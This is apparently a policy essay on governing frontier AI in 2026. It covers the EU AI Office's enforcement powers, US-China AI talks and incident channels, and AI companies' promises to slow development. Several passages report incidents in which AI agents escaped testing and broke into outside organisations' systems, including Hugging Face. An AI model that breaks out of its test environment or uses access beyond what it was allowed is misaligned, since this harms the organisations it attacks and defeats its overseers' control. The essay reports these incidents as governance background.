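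Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. But a company with sales of €40 billion, which could face a fine of €1.2 billion, would still expect to gain from a violation worth more than €600 million if it saw a 50 per cent chance of getting caught. Withdrawing a model could cost a company much more, but it would lose only European sales. The Commission cannot stop the company from training a model in California, and a company that thought it was close to superintelligence might be willing to lose its European customers.

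The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, kept the Commission's powers over models and gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems. The new powers cover products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can now enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices, with help from the police if the company resists. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. It can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules, which is its closest equivalent to a power to tax.

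The omnibus postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, will apply from December 2027 or August 2028 instead of August 2026. The official reason is that technical standards were late.

The AI Office can inspect premises only inside the EU, so it can search a company's office in Dublin but not its headquarters in San Francisco. Like Euratom, it has no authority over defence, because the Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

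### What an order owes to earlier integration

A Commission order to withdraw a dangerous model would be powerful mainly because of the single market, which grew out of the coal and steel pool and lets goods and services move freely between EU countries under common rules. An American company that received such an order would lose access to about 450 million people at once. If each country acted alone, the company could leave a small country that objected and keep serving its neighbours. The legal basis for the AI Act is the treaty article on harmonising this market, not a special power over security.

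The EU can have a single market without a single regulator. For example, national authorities enforce its data protection law, though Christoph notes that critics accuse some of them of inconsistency and of having too few resources. For general-purpose models, the AI Act gives enforcement to the Commission alone. The official reason, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88*, is to make the best use of expertise, but the choice also fits Moravcsik's view that common institutions can partly substitute for trust.

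The company could challenge the order in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Without a common court, the company could ask judges in 27 countries to suspend the order, and some might agree. Under the omnibus, national judges may check that an inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive, but they cannot review whether it is necessary. If the company refuses to pay a fine, national authorities must collect it after checking only that the decision is genuine, as they did for the High Authority.

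Majority voting matters at an earlier stage, when governments make the law. Since 1987 ministers have been able to pass most single-market laws without unanimity. They now need the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. It takes at least four governments to block a law. If the AI Act had needed unanimity, one government with an AI company to protect could have insisted on removing the Commission's power to withdraw models.

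The European Parliament, which voters have elected directly since 1979, may be the main reason the EU has the power to order a model's withdrawal. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament insisted on binding ones in 2023, and approved the final Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Europeans who dislike an order can vote for parties that would change the law. But most of the cost of withdrawing an American model would fall on Americans, who have no vote in European elections. They don't share a politics with the regulator, and their companies comply because they want to sell in Europe.

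### The members with companies to protect

Most EU members conceded little when they agreed to these rules. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Europe has no frontier AI companies. The companies with the most to lose were foreign, and their governments had no vote on the rules.

France and Germany were the exceptions. In 2023 Mistral AI, a new company in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, were trying to compete with the American companies. That November the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and campaigning against strict rules.

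The three countries had about 47 per cent of the EU's population, well over the 35 per cent required to block a law, but blocking it also required a fourth government. Negotiators reached a compromise in December. The rules remained binding, but the heaviest ones applied only to models with systemic risk. Companies that released their models openly, as Mistral often did, were excused from some of the paperwork unless the model posed such a risk. President Macron complained a few days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced, but all 27 governments approved the text in February 2024.

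France and Germany conceded more than other member states, and the exemption for open models gave them a little in return. They were outnumbered but not really outvoted, since they won enough changes to agree in the end. Their companies were also well behind the leaders, and France might have fought much harder if Mistral had been in OpenAI's position.

### The first four months of enforcement

A company can show that it meets its duties under the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

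The code is backed by a law, unlike companies' promises to one another. Meta still has to obey the Act, and Christoph reports that the Commission has told companies outside the code to expect more requests for information.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.) The office sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. In some requests it asked about security and outside testing, and in others it asked companies that had not published summaries of their training data to do so.

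The Commission has since focused on two incidents from the summer, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a similar one by Anthropic's model. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) explains that a testing partner mistakenly left Anthropic's model connected to the internet, and the model broke into the systems of three organisations.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The AI Office demanded more documents from OpenAI and Anthropic after finding those they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Both companies had replied by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU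 Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not yet fined anyone.

The Commission could lose such a case. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. The Commission could reply that developers of models with systemic risk must also assess the risks of developing them. If the Court rejected that argument, the AI Office might have no authority over a dangerous model until its developer released it, which could be too late.

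The AI Office may also have too few people. It added 38 staff in the summer, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and others also warned EU leaders that the most demanding rules rely on what companies say about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check, for example, how much computing power a company has used.

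A public body can get access to a model without the legal power to demand it. In May, The Decoder reported that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, while Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable legal powers, had already tested it. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency could test most of the leading models, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* (2026). The new powers may have helped, but OpenAI had offered access to one of its models before they took effect.

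### How Washington has responded

The American government objected to the rules before anyone could enforce them. In April 2025 its mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission criticising the draft code of practice. In August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital laws he thought discriminated against American companies. In December the US Trade Representative threatened to restrict European service companies in the United States and named Mistral as a possible target. Much of the dispute was about competition and online content laws, but Bloomberg expects that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could make it worse.

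American pressure has not visibly weakened the rules for general-purpose models. The omnibus left them in place and gave the AI Office more power. But the Commission has not yet issued an order that would cost an American company much. If it did, Washington might respond with tariffs on cars, which would hurt Germany far more than most other members. Germany could not veto the order, but it could put a lot of pressure on the Commission. Governments had a similar motive in the coal crisis of 1959, when they were unwilling to let a common decision hurt their own workers.

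Europe would also be unable to use any model it banned, including to find weaknesses in its own computer systems. The European Parliament is already worried about depending on the United States for access. In July one of its committees questioned Anthropic about American control over frontier models, according to White, a writer for the privacy association IAPP.

### Deep integration or absent rivals

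Decades of European integration may have made the AI Office's authority possible, or that authority may have been easy to create because the United States and China were not asked to join. If having no lead in AI to lose were enough, other regional organisations should have similar regulators. In 2024, the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had no frontier companies to protect either, but the guide to AI governance they published that year was voluntary. They had no common court or elected parliament that could have made it binding.

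The Commission has also ruled against the EU's most powerful members in other industries. In 2019 it blocked a merger between the train businesses of Germany's Siemens and France's Alstom. Both governments wanted the merger, partly to create a company big enough to compete with China's state-owned train maker. They objected and asked for changes to the merger rules, but they obeyed. This is better evidence for the first reading than anything the AI Office has done, because the members themselves had to give up something they wanted. However, trains matter much less to national security than frontier AI might.

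The EU's members conceded little under the AI Act because there were no rivals among them, and their existing integration let them turn a shared interest into binding orders. The AI Office is not a counterexample to the strong claim that a supranational body needs shared politics, because its members had shared courts and elections for decades before they created it. It also has not had to tell a member to give up a lead in AI, which a body that included the United States and China would have to do.

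The EU AI Office has legal authority over both American and Chinese companies, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, without needing either government's consent. It could therefore serve as a neutral inspector, but only if Washington believed it was impartial, and Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

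## The United States and China on AI, 2024 to 2026

Only the US and Chinese governments could make most of the leading AI companies stop training a model, although the EU can order a company to withdraw one from Europe. Between 2024 and 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but neither gave up any authority over its own companies.

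### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round of talks.

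When they met in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to concede much, since neither would want to hand that decision to a machine. Outsiders also can't check compliance, because the satellite images used to count missile silos don't show how far a commander relies on a computer's advice. Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, called the agreement an important point of convergence but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

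When Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but no talks had followed by May 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The two presidents then met in Beijing and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, as People's Daily Online reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

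The first session of the AI dialogue took place in September 2026, during trade talks in New York and Washington. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, it was led by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, who also negotiate over tariffs. A few days later, Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the texts the two governments published, which are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

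Trump said that Xi seemed to like the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording. The two governments did not give the same account even of a name, so it is risky to rely on one side's account of anything more important.

The day after the Shenzhen talks on 19 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Taken literally, the agreement would rule out the automatic guns that warships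 already use against missiles, so the presidents presumably meant something narrower.

| Meeting | What both governments put in writing | What only one side reported | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing jointly | Each side's complaints about the other | Nothing, as neither side made a promise |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important | Very little |
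| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Xi's liking for "super intelligence" (Trump) | Whether officials meet, but not whether they report every incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on guardrails | "Joint guardrails" (Trump), humans in all military decisions (Bessent), closer coordination to keep AI under human control (Xi) | Nothing yet |

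Bessent said the incident channel should carry prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

### How little trust there is

Officials on both sides express little trust in each other. Bessent said in November that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump said after the September summit that the Chinese "want to stop our progress" and that a country in the lead does not open up to others, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to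 preserve American dominance.

Trump seems to have some confidence in Xi personally. He told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Trump has two years left in office, and a useful agreement would have to last much longer.

The Pew Research Center found in spring 2025 that 77 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of China, down from 81 per cent a year earlier, and that 33 per cent called it an enemy, down from 42 per cent. These surveys do not measure whether Americans think China would keep a promise about AI, but a president who relied on such a promise would have to defend that decision to an electorate that mostly views China unfavourably.

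The closest precedent is discouraging. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its own companies, but they set up no inspections. Security firms saw fewer Chinese attacks for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, which China denied. American AI companies have since made accusations of their own. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence the Chinese company DeepSeek had used output from OpenAI's models to train a competing model. That November Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations.

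Chinese officials have their own reasons for suspicion. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that America's National Security Agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, now a leading Chinese maker of AI chips.

Existing channels have also failed during disputes. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon over the United States. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

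Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days. If she is right, Beijing would have to authorize an official to answer at once for the new AI channel to work, even if the two countries trusted each other more.

Unofficial talks have lasted longer than official ones. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together experts on AI and national security since October 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes these talks as "sustained by mutual interest, not mutual trust".

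Two participants published proposals in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. A government could use the hotline to explain that an attack was an accident before the other side retaliated. Neither government has endorsed the proposals, and those that The Straits Times describes do not include an inspection body.

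### Which institutions they would share

The United States and China have no common court, parliament or political party, and they disagree about whether international bodies should govern AI. China's foreign ministry repeated after the September summit that it wants the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Xi told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the organization could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", as Dawn reported in *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

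In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's non-binding resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly. The American resolution was about safe AI, and the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries use the technology. But under Trump, the United States has rejected international regulation of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the forty members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which can assess evidence but cannot make rules. 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

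In 1946 the Soviet Union feared losing every vote in a UN full of American allies. Today the United States has more reason to worry about losing votes, and it prefers direct talks with China, where nobody can outvote it. China's support for the UN does not show that it would accept a majority decision against its own companies, because the UN's AI panel and dialogue cannot issue orders and China can veto any order from the Security Council.

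Both governments say that humans must stay in control of AI. Jiang wants them to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise they could use the same words to justify very different levels of machine autonomy.

The domestic priorities of the United States and China overlap only partly. Chinese regulators have concentrated on making models follow the Communist Party's line, although the safety framework they updated in September 2025 covers many of the dangers that worry American researchers. This overlap is enough for the two countries to bargain over catastrophic risks, but not enough for either to accept being outvoted. Any agreement they reach soon will therefore almost certainly be intergovernmental.

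### What equal limits would cost

The United States has a large lead in computing power and probably a smaller one in models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI clusters the group had identified, and China 15 per cent, though its data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters. Trump claimed in September 2026 that America led by "at least a year", but he was explaining why he would not open up American AI to China, so he had a reason to make the lead sound large.

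If the United States had 75 units of computing power and China had 15, a cap of 50 for each would take 25 units from the United States and nothing from China, which could still more than triple its capacity. If each cut its capacity by a third instead, the United States would have 50 units and China 10. China would have to reduce its capacity although already far behind, and it would lose the chance to catch up. Both rules treat the countries equally in one sense, but each government will prefer the one that disadvantages it less.

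A pause in training raises the same difficulty. China would remain behind if both countries stopped on the same day, and the United States would lose its lead if each stopped on reaching the same level of capability. If that lead is only months long, an American president might accept losing it more easily than a cap on computing power, which would remove a far larger advantage.

Inspections would also burden the two countries unequally. The United States has more data centres to open to inspectors and probably more technical secrets to protect. China might have to reveal how much it depends on smuggled American chips. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

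Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. China would probably see this as a way to make the American lead permanent, unless the agreement said when the unequal terms would end. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises McGuire for treating US-China dialogue as an arms control negotiation. It is also sceptical of industry analyst Paul Triolo's more modest proposal that the two governments define red lines on issues such as cyberattacks and model theft.

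### Chips, minerals and open models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so access to them is the most obvious thing it could offer China in return for an agreement on AI. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. China did not have to accept any limits on AI in return, so Trump gave up a concession he might have traded for safety commitments.

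China did not want the chips very much. Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) that licensed chips were still not shipping nine months later. In November, Bessent described a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A government that fears dependence will not concede much for supplies its rival can cut off. Trump might have more to offer later. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he has suggested selling Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

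Rented computing power would be a safer concession to offer China than chips, because the United States could end the service if China broke an agreement, whereas it could not take back the chips. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad. It began to require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures.

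US negotiators may not be able to offer China chips as a concession. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that export controls were not part of the AI talks, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. This keeps the most bitter dispute between the two countries out of the talks, but also removes the easiest way to compensate China for an unequal limit.

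China's strongest leverage is its control over minerals that American industry needs. China imposed export controls on rare earths in 2025 and later eased them under a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. It also suspended a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

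China's most valuable concession might be to stop publishing the weights of its most capable models. Bessent wants to discuss how to keep terrorists and other groups from using AI for cyber or biological attacks, which is harder once weights are public because nobody can recall them. But open models win China customers and goodwill abroad. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as using them to court the rest of the world. China would therefore probably want more in return than the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects from the dialogue.

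### What each leader can deliver

Trump's position changed repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", then announced the joint guardrails when he got home. Rejecting an international regulator is compatible with accepting a deal with Xi, but Chinese officials would find it hard to predict which limits Trump would support.

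His advisers disagree as well. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, takes a harder line, according to KJZZ.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks this has left Trump less room to keep his promises to China. Some members would go much further than Trump on safety. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Others worry more about helping China. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China.

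A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, which means winning over both parties. Trump could make an agreement without the Senate, but his successor could abandon it, as Trump did in 2018 with Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran.

Xi has priorities that conflict with limits on AI, even though he does not face an election. China wants to make its own advanced chips and catch up with the United States. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces also want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. A rule that people must approve attacks would slow some of those decisions. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

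Outsiders would also find Chinese violations harder to detect than American ones. American journalists, courts and members of Congress can expose their own government when it breaks a promise. China has no independent equivalents, so the United States would need inspections more than China would.

Analysts who spoke to CNA think Beijing sees Trump as a restraint on tougher officials in Washington. Xi therefore has a good reason to keep relations friendly while Trump is in office, whether or not he trusts him.

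### First steps or substitutes for commitments

The two governments have at least moved from a single meeting in 2024 to a dialogue with named leaders and a planned incident channel. Brazil and Argentina also began with cooperation that included no verification, and they set up a joint inspectorate eleven years after their first nuclear agreement. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said of the trade talks in Shenzhen that easy agreements could help build "mutual trust", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If this also holds for AI, regular talks may make harder bargains possible.

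Some experts want the two governments to attempt those bargains now. In September 2026, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, from the Center for American Progress, urged them to discuss slowing development, define urgent dangers and share research.

On a sceptical view, both leaders have gained from the talks without giving anything up. James Chen, a professor at Tamkang University in Taiwan, said that Trump "desperately needed a win" after the midterm elections, and Xi gained international prestige. Promising guardrails may also reduce the pressure to adopt real ones.

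Kydd's theory supports the sceptics, because a government that meant to cheat would have willingly taken all of these steps. Suppose an American official thinks there is a one-in-three chance that China is trustworthy. If a trustworthy China would agree to a dialogue 90 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one 85 per cent of the time, the agreement should raise that estimate only to 35 per cent.

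The incident channel could provide much better evidence. A government that reported an accident in one of its laboratories would embarrass itself and might reveal a weakness. If a trustworthy China would report such an accident 60 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one 10 per cent of the time, a report would raise the same estimate from one in three to 75 per cent. These numbers are all illustrative. If American AI agents escaped again, as OpenAI's did in the spring of 2026, the United States could reassure China in the same way by reporting it. If Beijing first heard about the escape from the newspapers, it would have reason to trust Washington less.

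## Rival AI companies and promises to slow down

The US and China could not carry out an agreement on AI without the companies that build it, and those companies also fear slowing down alone. Suppose Anthropic would slow down if Google, OpenAI and xAI all did too, but a single holdout would spoil the result. With the payoffs of the first assurance game, Anthropic should slow down only if it sees at least a 2/3 chance that all three will. If the three decide independently, it has to be about 87 per cent sure that each one will slow down.

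### What the companies' leaders proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for governing frontier AI eight days apart in early summer 2026. OpenAI wanted federal rules to override state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that OpenAI had worked out this override in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors its plan depended on. Under Anthropic's plan, which accompanied Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the government would test frontier models, roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and block those that failed. Amodei also wanted democracies to coordinate on chips, export controls and safety standards, as Ojha explains in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*.

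Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a more international approach in early 2025, with a joint research centre for the most advanced AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and an inspectorate like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere.

Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on the INF Treaty. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that all the leading companies would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine.

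Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of the American frontier companies also signed a letter in July asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. By then, OpenAI had paused some of its own training because of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios.

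On 12 September Amodei set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic took the first immediately, promising outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

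Altman replied that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would not slow the race inside the companies. Hassabis also expressed support.

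On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of it all. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign.

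| Promise | Who made it | Condition | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down together (June) | Anthropic | Its rivals do the same and can prove it | Not settled |
| Admit outside evaluators (September) | Anthropic, then OpenAI | None | The evaluators, whom the company chooses |
| Internal controls and an outside audit (September) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None, but no legal force | Each company's own auditor |
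| Delay the next training run by at least six weeks (November) | Anthropic | None | Evaluators inside Anthropic |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research (November) | Anthropic | None, but only as an experiment | Evaluators inside Anthropic |

### Six weeks and fourteen days

The two November promises came in the second part of Amodei's essay, published on the 30th. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed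 over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if security was still inadequate in January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable, although it may use the model for safety and security work during that time. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

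The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. That is at most about 7 per cent of the training delay, because the company's research continues while the training run waits.

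The 14-day wait causes a longer delay if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Their result does not independently support Lifland's, because they used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

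### Whether the delay is a costly signal

By Kydd's reasoning, the delay is informative only if a company that merely wanted to look careful would have been less willing to delay. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, but also that Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

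Its cost is less certain. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before it sold shares to the public, so the delay did not affect what it was selling that month. Better security also protects Anthropic's own trade secrets. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), although index funds also had to buy them that day. If Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic gave up very little of its research lead, and the main cost will be lost sales if the next model comes out later.

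Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI thought there was a one-in-three chance that Anthropic would honour a mutual slowdown even when it could gain by cheating. If an honest Anthropic would have announced this delay 60 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 40 per cent, OpenAI should raise its estimate only to 43 per cent. Anthropic gave up more earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

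Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within hours of the November essay. They proposed future rules with flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, rather than a matching delay. OpenAI's earlier slowdowns were responses to its own problems. Besides its pause in the summer, it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September when its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

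OpenAI has matched the less demanding promise, to admit evaluators, but not the promise to delay. Only a few days have passed, and Osgood would have advised Anthropic to keep going for some time before giving up on a reply.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Even a rival willing to slow down could break competition law by agreeing to do so. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they weigh its benefits against its harms. A pact to slow AI could be treated as a bare agreement, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. It would be legally safer for companies to fund safety research together while each set its own development schedule,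 but that would not be a mutual slowdown.

Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver from competition law and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public announcements of the kind Osgood recommended for governments can therefore become evidence against companies that make them.

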